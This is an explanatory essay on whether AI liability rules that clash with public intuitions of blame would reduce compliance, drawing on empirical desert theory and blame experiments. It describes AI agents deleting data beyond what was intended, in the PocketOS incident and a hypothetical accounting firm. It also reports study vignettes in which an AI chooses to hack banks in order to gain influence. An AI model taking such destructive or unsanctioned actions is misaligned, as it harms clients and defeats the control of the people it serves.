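# Will AI liability rules that clash with public intuitions of blame lose compliance?

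## The claim and the premises it rests on

Lawmakers and courts are now working out the liability rules that will determine who pays when artificial intelligence goes wrong. They could assign liability to the company that built the system, the organisation that deployed it, the person who gave it instructions, or nobody. The rules they choose may not match ordinary people's views about who deserves to pay.

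In the 1990s, the legal scholar Paul Robinson and the psychologist John Darley set out a theory of criminal law called "empirical desert". They argued that people obey the law partly because they trust its moral judgments, and that a legal system loses this trust if it keeps punishing people who do not deserve it or letting off people who do. If they are right, and if the same holds outside criminal law, people could comply less with an AI liability rule that most of them find unjust.

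### Who pays for the lost records

A small accounting firm uses an AI agent, a program that carries out computer tasks on its own, to manage its clients' files. An employee types a vague instruction to clear out the old ones. The agent treats one client's archive as old and deletes it. No other copy exists, and the client loses $100,000. The software company that built the agent is the developer, the accounting firm is the deployer, and the employee is the user. "Operator" covers both the firm and the employee where the difference between them does not matter.

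In a similar case in April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the entire database and all the backups of PocketOS, a platform for rental businesses, in nine seconds, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). Unlike the accounting firm's client, PocketOS got its data back (Euronews, 2026).

If the law makes the developer pay, the firm and its employee owe nothing, however vague the instruction was, and the developer has a reason to make its agents ask before they delete anything. The developer will probably recover the cost by charging all its customers a little more. If the deployer pays, the reason to take care shifts to the accounting firm, which can keep backups, limit what the agent may touch and train its staff. If the user alone pays, one employee faces a bill that may exceed a year's salary, and the client may collect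 only part of it. If no one pays, the client bears the whole loss, though it had no say in the agent's use.

The law can reach these results in several ways. Negligence makes people pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. The client would have to show that the employee was careless in typing a vague instruction, the firm in keeping no backup, or the developer in selling an agent with no confirmation step. Strict liability requires no proof of carelessness. Its main example is product liability, under which a manufacturer pays for harm from a defective product even if it took every reasonable precaution. Vicarious liability makes one person answer for another's wrong, most often an employer for an employee's. Under no-fault compensation, a fund or an insurer pays the victim without looking for a wrongdoer, much as workers' compensation pays injured employees whether or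 not the employer was careless. So "no one is liable" can mean either that the client bears the loss or that a fund covers it and nobody is blamed.

AI agents fit awkwardly into English liability law. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of lawyers and academics chaired by a senior judge, issued a non-binding statement on liability for AI. According to *AI and liability* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the panel concluded that an AI system is not a legal person, so no court can hold it liable. It also concluded that nobody can be vicariously liable for what an AI system does, because vicarious liability requires another person who committed the wrong. An employer can still be vicariously liable for an employee who carelessly misuses AI.

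On that view, the accounting firm pays if the employee's instruction was careless. If the instruction was reasonable but the agent carried it out badly, the client has to find carelessness elsewhere, and may not find any. The panel made an exception for certain special duties, such as a hospital's duty to treat its patients safely, where the organisation is likely to be liable even if it used the AI with care. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the panel also thought a developer is more likely to be liable the more its system does without human input.

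All of this is civil law, in which one party claims money from another, but Robinson and Darley built their theory for criminal law, in which the state punishes. Robinson (1996) observed in *The Criminal-Civil Distinction and the Utility of Desert* that apparently every society with a developed legal system keeps the two apart. Simons (2008), in *The Crime/Tort Distinction*, lists the main differences between criminal law and tort, the part of civil law that deals with wrongs such as negligence. A victim chooses whether to sue, while the state can prosecute without the victim's consent. Criminal courts can take away a person's liberty, so they demand much stronger proof.

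The most important difference here is that criminal punishment should fit the offender's culpability, whereas civil damages normally follow the size of the loss. Simons gives the example of three car accidents with identical injuries. One was caused by a flaw in the car that the manufacturer could not have prevented with any amount of care, one by a driver who looked away for a moment, and one by a driver who overtook dangerously on a busy highway. The manufacturer and both drivers pay the same amount, except in the small number of cases where courts award punitive damages. The client in the running case therefore recovers $100,000 whether the employee was slightly vague or grossly reckless.

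Simons also borrows a distinction from the legal economist Robert Cooter, who says criminal law always imposes a sanction while tort law sometimes only sets a price. A legislature that makes developers pay for every archive their agents delete may regard the payments as a cost of selling agents rather than an accusation. That would weaken any comparison with criminal law, because Robinson and Darley were writing about condemnation. But people may still take a court order to pay as a finding of blame, and Simons says one function of tort law is to reinforce social norms.

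### Empirical desert and its four routes to obedience

"Desert" here means what a person deserves. Moral philosophers work it out by reasoning from principles of right and good, and Robinson (2007), in *The Role of Moral Philosophers*, calls the result deontological desert. Empirical desert is what ordinary people judge a person to deserve when researchers ask them. The two can differ. Suppose two employees give their AI agents the same loose instruction, and only one agent deletes anything important. Philosophers disagree about whether that kind of bad luck makes a person deserve more punishment, and Robinson thinks both sides have plausible arguments. A researcher studying empirical desert can ask a sample of people about the two cases without settling that dispute.

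Robinson concedes that shared intuitions of justice may be wrong, since they show only what people believe to be just. He argues for following them anyway on practical grounds, because the benefits come from the community's perception that courts are doing justice, whether or not a philosopher would agree. The theory's central concept is moral credibility, the law's reputation for condemning what the community thinks deserves condemnation and nothing else. Robinson and Darley's *The Utility of Desert* (1997) made the original case that effective crime control depends on this reputation. *The Disutility of Injustice* (Robinson, Goodwin and Reisig, 2010) traces four routes by which it produces obedience.

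Stigma is the most familiar mechanism. An offender can lose friends and work after a conviction, at almost no expense to the state. But other people will shun a convicted person only if they believe the courts convict those who deserve it. For the accounting firm, the nearest parallel is a judgment that other clients either take as proof of carelessness or ignore.

A legal system also needs witnesses to come forward, jurors to follow the judge's instructions, police and prosecutors to apply the rules as written, and offenders to accept the process. Robinson and colleagues expect people who find the system unjust to cooperate less. Jurors may disregard their instructions, for example, and officials may make up rules of their own. They regard these quieter forms of resistance as more common than vigilantism.

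They think that the law's influence on social norms may matter most. They argue that people behave well mainly because of their own conscience and the opinion of family, friends and colleagues, and much less because they fear official punishment. Criminal law helps build and maintain the norms behind those pressures, and in a society as diverse as the United States, it may be the only thing that does so across every cultural and ethnic group. A legal system with a poor record loses this influence. Bowers and Robinson (2012), in *Perceptions of Fairness and Justice*, write that people can then dismiss its next condemnation as "wrong again".

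The remaining route is deference in doubtful cases. Some acts look harmless but do serious damage, and someone unsure about such an act is more likely to obey a ban if the law has usually matched the community's judgment. This matters for AI because few people have a settled sense of whether it is wrong to give a machine a vague order. An employee who trusts the law might learn from a new rule that it is wrong. But deference also makes a clash less likely, because where people have no firm view for a rule to contradict, they may simply adopt the judgment behind it.

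All of these routes depend on a reputation that builds up over many cases. Robinson and Holcomb (2022), in *The Criminogenic Effects of Damaging Criminal Law's Moral Credibility*, restate the theory, reply to its critics, and attribute the damage to a system that regularly departs from the community's judgments. One strange verdict should therefore do little harm. A single unpopular rule about AI might also do little harm, unless it produced many well-publicised cases or added to other laws that people already thought unjust.

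### Legitimacy and deterrence

People have other reasons to obey, the simplest of which is deterrence. The accounting firm may keep backups because they cost less than a $100,000 award, and in that case its managers' opinion of the rule doesn't affect whether it complies.

The psychologist Tom Tyler offers a different explanation based on legitimacy, the belief that an authority is entitled to be obeyed. In his work, this belief starts with fair procedure, in which decision makers are neutral and consistent, treat people with respect, and let them put their side. Bowers and Robinson stress that such perceptions do not depend on the outcome. A firm that loses after a fair hearing may dislike the rule and still accept the court's right to apply it. Moral credibility, by contrast, depends directly on the outcome, meaning who is held liable and for how much.

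If Tyler's account is the better one, a government could keep people obeying an unpopular AI rule by making it openly and applying it fairly. If Robinson's is better, fair hearings would help but could not make up for a long run of results that people think are wrong. Bowers and Robinson believe that fair procedure and moral credibility usually work together. In the uncommon case where a legal system can pursue only one, they tentatively choose moral credibility. They suspect that people's ideas of fair procedure are easier to change than their sense of who deserves what, so going against those ideas would do less harm. Robinson is not a neutral judge of this, because he has defended empirical desert for decades.

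The three motives can be hard to tell apart from the outside, because a firm that keeps backups out of fear looks the same as one that thinks the rule is just. Similarly, if companies stop complying with a rule that the public dislikes, the cause may be lost moral credibility, weak enforcement, or anger at how the legislature passed the rule.

### The argument in four premises

Applied to AI, the argument runs as follows:

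1. People broadly agree on whom to blame when an AI system causes harm.
2. Some liability rules place the cost on someone else.
3. Such a clash lowers the law's moral credibility, and with it people's willingness to obey.
4. The effect reaches the people whose compliance the rules need.

The conclusion that unpopular AI liability rules will lose compliance needs all four, and each could fail in its own way.

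Without broad agreement on blame, there is no community judgment for a rule to contradict. If half the public blames the accounting firm for the lost archive and half blames the developer, any rule will disappoint many people, but none will offend everyone. Robinson himself claims only that people rank offences in much the same order, at least for a core of wrongs: physical aggression, taking property without consent, and deceit. Further from that core, he expects disagreement, depending on how closely the new conduct seems to resemble the core wrongs. The lost archive falls outside the core, because nobody attacked, robbed or deceived the client. His claim is also about how bad one offence is compared with another, whereas in an AI case people have to divide the blame for one event among several parties.

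A liability rule can also differ from public judgments of blame without offending people's sense of justice. Someone can think that the employee was at fault and still be content for the firm to pay, because the firm has insurance and profits from the agent. Vicarious liability clashes with public intuitions only where people object to the firm paying.

If an AI liability rule clashes with people's intuitions of blame, they might break that rule. They might also come to trust the law less in general, and so become less willing to obey rules unrelated to AI. Robinson and Darley's theory is mainly about the general loss of trust, whereas a regulator drafting an AI rule will worry first about whether people obey that rule.

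The move from criminal to civil law causes the most trouble on the question of reach. Bowers and Robinson define the relevant community as the people whom a rule will govern. For a state's criminal code, that means the state's residents, so the people whose sense of justice counts are also the people who must obey. AI liability rules mostly bind companies. Read literally, the definition would make the judgments of developers and deployers the ones that matter, and their managers may see the lost archive quite differently from the public. Companies also have lawyers and insurers, who can keep them compliant with a rule that nobody at the company thinks is fair. Public opinion could still influence companies indirectly, through customers, employees and jurors.

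Much therefore depends on which of three kinds of compliance is meant. Regulated parties can obey the rule, as when the developer adds a confirmation step, the firm keeps backups, or whoever loses in court pays the award. Officials and jurors can apply the rule. The public can cooperate, as when the employee reports the deletion though it would be easy to keep quiet, or the client goes to court though it would be easier to complain online. Stigma, norms and deference mostly concern the regulated parties, while Robinson and colleagues' point about cooperation mostly concerns everyone else. A rule can secure one kind of compliance without the others. For example, a developer might fully follow a strict liability rule while jurors who blame the employee quietly award the client half of what it lost.

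## Whom people blame when an AI system causes harm

Psychologists have run many experiments that bear on the first premise, that people broadly agree about blame. Most of the older ones are about car crashes, and since 2025 researchers have added stories about hospital software, chatbots and AI agents. In nearly all of them, participants, usually recruited online, read a short invented story in which a system causes harm and then judge each party involved. Each group reads a version that differs in one detail, such as whether a person was supervising the system, and the researchers compare the groups' answers.

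Some researchers ask participants to rate each party's blame separately from 0 to 100, which allows them to blame everyone heavily. Others ask people to divide 100% of the fault among the parties, as a jury might, or to rank the parties from most to least responsible. Lawmakers have to decide who pays a single sum in damages, so shares and rankings are more useful to them than ratings. However, most of the evidence consists of ratings.

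### Supervision and design in a hospital

*In the loop, out of sync* (2026), an anonymised abstract for a conference in Utrecht, describes two experiments with 780 people in total. In the story, a hospital uses an AI tool to sort incoming patients by urgency. The tool wrongly marks one patient as low priority, and the patient dies a preventable death. Participants judged the responsibility of the tool, the nurse who operated it, the IT staff who designed it, and the hospital board that commissioned it.

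The first experiment, with 260 people, varied the nurse's role. A nurse "in the loop" had to approve each of the tool's decisions before it took effect. A nurse "on the loop" stepped in only when necessary. A nurse "out of the loop" had no control once the tool was running. Participants held the nurse about equally responsible in the first two versions and far less responsible in the last, a drop of more than 1.39 standard deviations. Psychologists usually call anything above 0.8 large. Ratings of the IT staff and the board also changed when the nurse was out of the loop, by more than 0.73 standard deviations, but ratings of the tool stayed the same.

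Regulators and legal scholars put a lot of weight on the difference between approving a decision and merely being able to stop it, but these participants hardly distinguished between the two. If they are typical, the public would blame an employee who could have stopped an AI agent from deleting a client's files about as much as one who clicked "yes" to the deletion. A rule that treated the two employees very differently would then rest on a distinction that most people don't make.

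The second experiment, with 520 people, also varied how well the hospital had designed the arrangement, based on two conditions that the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set for meaningful human control. The system must respond to the reasons that the people in charge would think decisive, and someone who understands its abilities and limits must be answerable for what it does. When the hospital failed to meet these conditions, participants held the IT staff and the board more responsible, but they did not hold the nurse any less responsible.

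The shift towards the IT staff and the board was statistically clear but small. With the other factors in the experiment set aside, it accounted for only about 2% of the variation in ratings of the IT staff and 3% for the board. The hospital is also both developer and deployer, because its IT staff built the tool and its board put it into service. Under vicarious liability, a court would probably make the hospital pay in every version of the story. The experiment is therefore much more informative about whom the public blames inside an organisation than about how the public would divide damages between two companies.

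The abstract also makes a claim much like Robinson and Darley's, that unintuitive rules undermine compliance, but neither experiment measured compliance.

### Users who break a rule and users who don't

In the hospital story, the nurse did nothing obviously wrong except fail to catch the tool's mistake. Several studies suggest that wrongdoing is the main thing people look for when assigning blame. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) ran three studies with 628 people, using stories about automated driving, medicine and military decisions in which a person and a machine each acted independently. Participants blamed whichever of the two had violated a norm, or standard of behavior, and the effect was the same size for people and machines. In the third study, the more participants blamed one party, the less they blamed the other.

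Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, found a similar pattern for users in a story about a bank theft. When the user ordered an AI system to make money by hacking bank accounts, participants gave the user an average of 87 out of 100 for blame. When the user only asked the system to make money and the system chose hacking by itself, the average fell to 50. It was still 49 in the most extreme version, where the system also picked its own goal, deciding that money would increase its influence over society.

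The user's conduct mattered a great deal, but how far the system strayed from the user's request made almost no difference. People still put a fair amount of blame on innocent users for a crime they neither wanted nor ordered. The employee in the accounting firm could be blamed in the same way, because their vague instruction looks much more like "make money" than "hack the bank".

Carro and Lagnado disagree with Meier and colleagues on one point, finding that it did matter whether the party breaking the norm was a person. When they swapped the roles, so that the AI system gave the criminal order and a person carried it out, participants rated the system's blame at 57, compared with 87 for a human who gave the same order.

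### What happens when a developer enters the story

Most of these stories leave out the system's developer. Carro and Lagnado added one in a later study with 160 people. In the version where the user orders the hacking, the developer had learned from its own security tests that the system could attack banks, and released it anyway to beat its competitors. In the version where the user only asks for money, the developer had never run the tests.

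Participants blamed the developer heavily, and about as much for ignoring the test results as for not testing at all. In the first version, the developer scored about 78 for blame, against 88 for the user who had given a criminal order. The developer scored highest for foresight, at 81. Participants apparently assumed that a company knows what its product can do, even when it is far removed from the particular theft.

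Adding the developer also lowered blame ratings for the user, especially where the user had made only the harmless request, but barely changed those for the AI system. The user's ratings fell even though participants rated each party separately and could have left them unchanged. Whether the developer is a party to a court case may therefore matter a lot. Jurors who hear only about the accounting firm and its employee could judge both more harshly than jurors who also hear that the developer sold an agent with no confirmation step.

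But Carro and Lagnado got a similar fall in another study by describing the AI system as two parts, a language model that plans and a tool that acts. The user who only asked for money scored 28 for blame instead of 50, though the new description added only more candidates for blame and no new wrongdoing. This makes it hard to treat any single score from these experiments as the public's settled view of a user.

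Research on car crashes also suggests that people blame companies heavily. Stojilović, Franklin and colleagues (2024), in *Are autonomous vehicles blamed differently?*, asked 2,647 people about a collision between an ordinary car and a taxi that either had a human driver or drove itself. When a human was driving the taxi, participants gave the taxi company a blame score of 35 out of 100 and the driver's instructor 21. When the taxi drove itself, the company's score rose to 68, and the manufacturer got 66 and the programmer 71. Participants also blamed the injured driver of the other car slightly more when the taxi drove itself, at 26 instead of 21.

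In this story, the taxi company is the deployer and the manufacturer is the developer, and their scores are almost the same. People seem to look beyond the machine for a company to blame, but it is much less clear that they blame one company more than the other.

### Why the car-crash studies contradict each other

Psychologists began with automated cars because these were the first automated systems that many people could imagine killing someone. The results seem to conflict. Some studies found that people blame the human more than the automated car, and others found the reverse.

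The best-known study, *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020), used stories in which a car kills a pedestrian. Each car has two drivers, either of which can be a person or a machine. One drives while the other monitors and can take over. In some stories, only the second driver makes a mistake, by swerving into the pedestrian when the car was on a safe course. Participants blamed that driver, whether human or machine. In others, the first driver heads for the pedestrian and the second fails to step in, so both are at fault. In these cases, participants blamed the human more than the machine.

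In the researchers' first study, making a mistake added about 64 points to a driver's rating on a 100-point scale. When both the human and the machine made mistakes, the human was rated about 17 points higher. That gap shrank to about 11 points when participants read more realistic stories that looked like newspaper articles, and to less than 3 points when YouGov put the same articles to a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans. The remaining gap was still statistically significant, but one that small would hardly make a fair rule unfair.

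Matija Franklin, Edmond Awad and David Lagnado reported the opposite in 2021, finding that people blamed automated drivers more than human ones, according to Carro and Lagnado. *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver*, from the Society for Risk Analysis, describes a similar result from experiments on partly automated cars by Peng Liu of Tianjin University and colleagues. When the automation caused a crash, participants blamed the system and its manufacturer more than they blamed a human driver who caused the same crash. They also thought the automated crash was more severe and less acceptable. Liu and colleagues suspect that such crashes provoke stronger negative feelings, and that anger makes people assign more blame.

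In *Not in Control, but Liable?*, Zhai, Wang and Liu (2024) ran seven experiments with 2,668 participants on how people judge the occupant of a vehicle that injures a pedestrian. The occupant was the owner of a private driverless car, a passenger in a driverless taxi, or a passenger in an ordinary taxi. Although none of them was driving, participants held the occupants of the driverless cars more responsible than the ordinary taxi passenger. Participants thought these occupants should have foreseen what might happen if they used a driverless car, but did not think they had more control over the vehicle.

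These findings are easier to reconcile given what each team compared. Awad and colleagues asked people to judge a person and a machine in the same car. Liu and colleagues compared a crash caused by a machine with the same crash caused by a person. Zhai and colleagues compared passengers with other passengers. Someone could consistently believe that a supervising driver is more to blame than the machine they should have corrected, that a machine's crash is worse than a person's, and that riding in a driverless car is a risk the rider chose to take.

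The comparisons also matter to different legal questions. A study that compares a machine's crash with a person's may help predict whether companies will face larger awards when they replace people with machines, but it cannot predict how a court or jury would divide those awards between a user and a company. The shared-control studies are a better guide to that division because the user and the machine both contributed to the same accident. The accounting firm's case is of this type if the employee's instruction was careless and the agent also carried it out badly.

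Missing facts explain some of the remaining conflict. Stojilović and colleagues first gave participants an unclear account of the crash, and participants blamed the self-driving car a little more than the human taxi driver, 64 against 60. The gap disappeared after participants learned whether the driver or the car had meant to crash, wanted to, could foresee the crash, was good at driving, and had tried to prevent it. Trying to prevent the crash was one of the things that reduced blame most. People seem to be more suspicious of the machine when they know less about what happened. Headlines leave out many of these facts, while jurors hear evidence for days, so jurors' judgments may differ from those of people who only read the news.

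Stojilović and colleagues also suggest that the severity of the harm could matter. They point to earlier work by Qiyuan Zhang and others in which automated cars received more blame than human drivers in five of six crash scenarios. The exception was a pedestrian stepping out from behind a stopped bus, which a human driver could more easily have expected.

### Blame, cause and payment

Some disagreement also comes from whether people are asked who caused the harm, who is to blame, or who should pay. A person is a cause of a harm if their action helped bring it about. The client's archive would still exist if the employee had not typed the instruction, so the employee is one cause of the loss even if the instruction was perfectly sensible. Blaming the employee also requires judging that they did something wrong. People can blame the employee and still be content for the firm to pay.

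People can answer the three questions differently. In Carro and Lagnado's story about a bank theft, the AI system that carried out the order to steal scored 62 as a cause but only 47 for blame, while the human who gave the order scored high on both. Awad and colleagues asked about blame and cause separately in their first three studies but combined the answers in their main analysis, so their main result does not measure blame alone.

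Fewer researchers have asked who should pay. Gabriel Lima and colleagues did so in 2023. According to *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), respondents in that study held both developers and users responsible for harm done by machines, but expected developers to pay more. This matters for the premise because a rule that makes the developer pay may suit people who think the user was equally at fault.

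The size of the payment can also depend on whether a machine or a person caused the harm. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, participants thought the victim of an automated crash should receive more compensation than the victim of a human driver. Rachlinski and Wistrich's *Judging Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) found a similar pattern among 967 trial judges, who assigned more liability to a self-driving car than to a human-driven one for the same accident and regarded identical injuries as more serious when the self-driving car caused them.

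People may even want a company to pay when its car did nothing wrong. *Public Perception and Autonomous Vehicle Liability*, a summary from the driverless-car advocacy group PAVE, offers one explanation. After a crash that was not the automated car's fault, people notice that its occupant was not in control and imagine what might have happened if the occupant had been driving. If they conclude that a human could have avoided the crash, the company looks responsible because it replaced the human driver. The accounting firm's client might likewise reason that a human clerk would have asked before deleting anything.

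### A Korean test of whether explaining the law changes judgments

Cho and colleagues have not posted results from the largest recent experiment on these questions, *Understanding Attitudes toward Autonomous Vehicle in Tort Liability*. They registered the trial in December 2025, with a planned sample of 6,200 adults in South Korea, and finished it in March 2026.

Each participant acts as a judge in six traffic cases drawn from a set of 30. In every case, a car hits another car or a pedestrian at a junction at night. The researchers vary whether the defendant's car drives itself or has a human driver, and how much the injured person was also at fault. For self-driving cars, they also vary whether the car has an advanced infrared camera that might have prevented the accident, and whether it is better than a human at predicting and avoiding accidents. Participants divide the fault between the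 two sides, choose an award for pain and suffering on top of a fixed 30 million won (roughly $22,000) for medical costs and lost wages, and rate their confidence in each answer. The results will show whether any prejudice against automated cars affects the division of fault, the size of the award, or both.

Before judging the cases, 4,200 of the participants watched a video lasting less than a minute. Half saw an explanation of how Korean civil courts work. The other half learned that liability exists not only to compensate victims but also to prevent accidents, by giving people and companies a reason to invest in safety. Within each half, some participants also answered two questions about that preventive purpose, to make them think harder about it.

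This part of the trial is relevant to whether unpopular liability rules can work. A legislature might make developers pay because they are best placed to make agents safer, even if the public blames users. If a short explanation of that reasoning changes people's judgments, some clashes between law and intuition may be fairly easy to reduce. If it doesn't, lawmakers will have to accept the clash or change the rule. A pilot with 300 people in November 2025 was discouraging. It found some prejudice against automated cars in judgments of fault but none in awards of damages, and no sign that the information had any effect. However, the pilot had only about 100 people per version, and the full trial is more than ten times larger.

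In March 2026, the researchers added another group of 2,000 people, who judged the same cases in everyday language. "Comparative negligence", for example, became a question about sharing responsibility. Comparing this group with the others should give some idea of whether legal vocabulary changes how people assign fault. But the researchers recruited this group separately and later, and these people watched no video, so a difference could also come from the change of sample or the missing video.

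The trial can test whether Koreans are harsher on an automated car than on a human driver. But participants divide fault between the injured person and a single defendant, so even a clear result will not show whether they want the car's owner or its manufacturer to pay.

### How much people agree

In Carro and Lagnado's first study, 50 people disagreed widely about how much to blame a user who had only asked the AI system to make money. The average blame rating was 45 out of 100, but the standard deviation, which measures how widely the ratings are spread, was 35. Ratings picked at random between 0 and 100 would have had a standard deviation of about 29, so many participants must have chosen scores near one end or the other, and few held the moderate view that the average suggests.

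Nguyen and colleagues provide the best evidence on how people divide fault, because their 199 American participants acted as jurors and assigned percentages of fault. Each participant judged two of four stories after learning three simplified legal tests: whether a party failed to take reasonable care, whether the harm would have happened without that failure, and whether the harm was foreseeable. Participants could at first assign fault to the AI system. The researchers then told them that it is not a legal person, so they had to divide all the fault among the victim, the deployer and the user.

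People mostly agreed that the deployer was not at fault when it had done nothing to cause the harm. In a story about scammers who used a cloned voice to fake a kidnapping, 85% of the responses assigned the deployer no fault. In one about a harmful weight-loss plan, 91% did. People agreed less when the deployer had contributed to the harm. In one story, which resembles the accounting firm's case, an AI agent deletes business data without checking with anyone, and the victim, who managed the shared server, had ignored two emails advising backups. Only about half of the responses put the deployer's share of the fault between 25% and 50%, and about a third put the victim's between 50% and 70%. One participant assigned 60% to the victim, 40% to the deployer and none to the user, while another split the fault equally among the three.

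The accounting firm's client did less to deserve blame than this victim, since it never ran the server or ignored a warning. People might therefore agree more readily that the client should not bear the loss. They would still have to divide the fault among the firm, its employee and the developer, and the data contain no evidence that they would agree on how to do so.

People do share a sense of what makes someone more or less at fault. Participants also answered yes-or-no questions about whether each party had helped cause the harm, had a duty to prevent it and was able to prevent it. When a participant's answers counted more heavily against one party than another, the participant gave that party at least as much fault in 84% of comparisons, compared with 58% if the shares had been shuffled at random. But when a participant's answers were identical for two parties, the shares came within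 10 percentage points of each other only 37% of the time, compared with 27% by chance. Participants' answers also predicted their own allocations better than other people's in the same story, which means that they disagreed about the parties' conduct as well.

This resembles the agreement on rank order that Robinson expects for core offences, but it does not help a liability rule much, because dividing damages by percentage of fault depends on the numbers that people seem least able to agree on.

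Even the ranking is weak across a wide range of cases. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 815 Americans short stories about AI systems causing harm and asked them to rank the parties from 1, the most responsible, to 3. Users had an average rank of about 1.8, the developer or deployer about 2.0, and the AI system about 2.2. Random rankings would put all three at 2.0. The averages are close partly because they combine very different cases, such as a student copying a wrong answer and a person deliberately spreading false news. People might agree strongly about each case and still produce averages near 2.0. The labels are also ambiguous. When a restaurant's chatbot gives a customer dangerous advice about allergies, the restaurant could count as the user or the deployer.

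These rankings were fairly stable. Participants who read articles warning about catastrophic risks from AI became less confident in safety testing and more negative about AI's effect on society, but their rankings of users and companies hardly changed. Greater alarm about AI therefore does not necessarily lead people to demand that companies answer for it.

Groups and countries agree on some narrow points. In Awad and colleagues' national sample, 33 of the 40 demographic groups blamed the human more than the car or its maker, including groups on both sides of American politics. But the average gap was so small that this is weak evidence of how strongly any group felt. Zhai and colleagues found the same extra responsibility for occupants of driverless cars in China and South Korea. Stojilović and colleagues recruited participants from many countries, most heavily from the UK, South Africa,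 Portugal and Poland, but did not report whether the countries differed. Most of the other participants were American or British, and they were often paid online survey takers.

None of these cross-country comparisons covers the choice between the developer, the deployer and the user, which matters most for AI liability law. The evidence on how people divide blame between developers and deployers is particularly thin. Hou and colleagues offered the two as a single option, and the hospital in the Utrecht abstract was both. Nguyen and colleagues left out the developer, arguing that two companies can settle their shares by contract. Only Stojilović and colleagues asked about the two separately, and their participants blamed them almost equally. A law that shifted liability from one company to the other might therefore offend very few people. Many more would probably disagree with shifting it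 from a company to a careful user, or to a victim who had no part in the accident.

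## When people blame the machine itself

Several of these experiments let participants blame the AI system as well as the people around it, and many did. But a court can't hold an AI system liable, because it is not a legal person and owns nothing it could pay with. If the public thinks the agent was at fault for deleting the accounting client's archive, every available rule will hold liable either someone the public blames less or no one, so the law could conflict with public intuitions even if people agreed completely about blame.

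### The retribution gap

The legal philosopher John Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), separates two problems that arise when a robot injures someone. The victim may find nobody who has to pay, which he calls a compensation gap. He thinks lawmakers can close that gap with strict liability, vicarious liability or an insurance fund. People may also want to see someone punished for the injury and find nobody who deserves it. He calls this a retribution gap and considers it much harder to close. His argument has six steps:

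1. When an agent causes harm, people look to blame and punish that agent, or someone responsible for it.
2. As robots do more, they will cause more harm.
3. So people will look to punish robots, or the manufacturers and programmers behind them.
4. But neither the robots nor the people behind them will be fitting targets.
5. If people want to punish someone and no one is a fitting target, there is a retribution gap.
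6. So the spread of robots will open up a retribution gap.

Danaher's evidence that people look for someone to punish comes partly from experiments by the psychologists Kevin Carlsmith and John Darley, the same Darley who developed empirical desert with Robinson. Participants matched punishments to how wrong the act was and how blameworthy the offender was, even when they said they cared more about deterrence. Danaher adds that people will punish someone who breaks a group's rules even when doing so leaves them worse off.

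Danaher then argues that the usual targets of punishment do not fit. To deserve punishment, an agent must understand that its action could do harm, and must intend the harm or be reckless or grossly negligent about it. He doubts that a machine can have such states of mind. He also points out that punishing something other than a person rarely satisfies the public. After the 2008 financial crisis, many people wanted bankers punished, and fining the banks did not satisfy them. Programmers and manufacturers are poor targets because a system that learns can behave in ways its makers never expected, and because large teams build such systems, so each person's share of the blame may be tiny compared with the harm. Danaher claims only that blaming makers becomes harder as machines act more independently, not that makers are never to blame.

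He expects people to fill the gap with scapegoats. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. People near Phoenix later threw rocks at Waymo's self-driving vans and slashed their tyres, though Waymo had nothing to do with the crash. Kraaijeveld (2019), in *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)*, thinks this looks like scapegoating, but he concedes that nobody can be certain why the attackers did it.

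Danaher also cites Robinson to argue that people may lose respect for the law if they feel someone deserves blame for what a robot did and the courts cannot find anyone to blame. This applies the empirical desert argument to a failure to punish, and it concerns criminal law. A similar problem could arise in civil law when a victim gets money but no one is blamed. Suppose a no-fault fund pays the accounting firm's client the full $100,000. That closes the compensation gap, but no one has answered for the loss, which the client may also have wanted.

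### Is anyone really blameless?

One objection to the argument is that the makers and users are not innocent. A developer that sells an agent with no confirmation step may simply be careless, and holding careless people responsible is nothing new. The philosopher Deborah Johnson argues that responsibility gaps will arise only if designers choose to let them. Henrik Sætra argues that people who deploy a system they neither understand nor control are responsible because they chose to deploy it. In the case of war, *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (Himmelreich 2019) rejects the assumption, on which the case for a gap depends, that commanders have no control over whether an autonomous weapon does harm.

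Danaher anticipates the reply that it may be reckless to build any highly autonomous machine that could hurt someone. He answers that the law does not treat the makers of other useful devices that way when people misuse them, and that it would be unfair to punish designers for behaviour they could not reasonably have expected. He also considers making a company's senior managers answer for its robots, as military commanders answer for their troops. He accepts that this might work, but says it could punish people who do not deserve it. He gives the example of Tomoyuki Yamashita, a Japanese general executed for his troops' war crimes, although communications had broken down and he allegedly did not know about the crimes. Strict rules of this kind could also slow the development of safer machines, and they would be hard to apply to developers scattered across the world with no clear hierarchy.

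Much of this disagreement is about how careless someone has to be to be held responsible. Danaher sets the bar for punishment at gross negligence and excludes ordinary negligence. Civil courts award damages for ordinary negligence, so the objection covers many more cases in civil law than in criminal law. The objection also gets stronger as accidents accumulate. After the PocketOS deletion, a developer could hardly claim that a similar accident was unforeseeable. Ordinary people also seem quick to find carelessness, as Carro and Lagnado's participants did in a developer that had never run security tests. A true gap would then exist only where everyone took reasonable care, and ordinary people may think such cases are rarer than philosophers do.

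Kraaijeveld accepts that gaps can occur but thinks people should resist the urge to punish that creates them. He borrows an argument from the philosopher Isaac Wiegman. Anger makes punishment feel right regardless of its effects, but people probably evolved to feel this way because punishment had useful effects, such as keeping others cooperative. They would therefore have the feeling whether or not punishment had any value apart from its effects, so the feeling is not evidence of such value. Kraaijeveld concludes that nobody should act on it when a robot causes harm and there is no fitting target. He suggests that people rehearse a plan, much as some psychologists recommend for unconscious prejudice: if I hear of harm by a robot and cannot find anyone to blame, I will think that retribution is the wrong response.

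This may be sound moral advice, but it does little to answer Danaher's worry about the law. Empirical desert depends on what people actually feel, and Kraaijeveld offers no evidence that a whole population would take up his exercise. Danaher mentions a more promising possibility. Some legal scholars think intuitions about punishment vary with culture and can change. If so, growing experience of harm by machines might make people less retributive without Kraaijeveld's exercise.

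### Do people want to punish AI?

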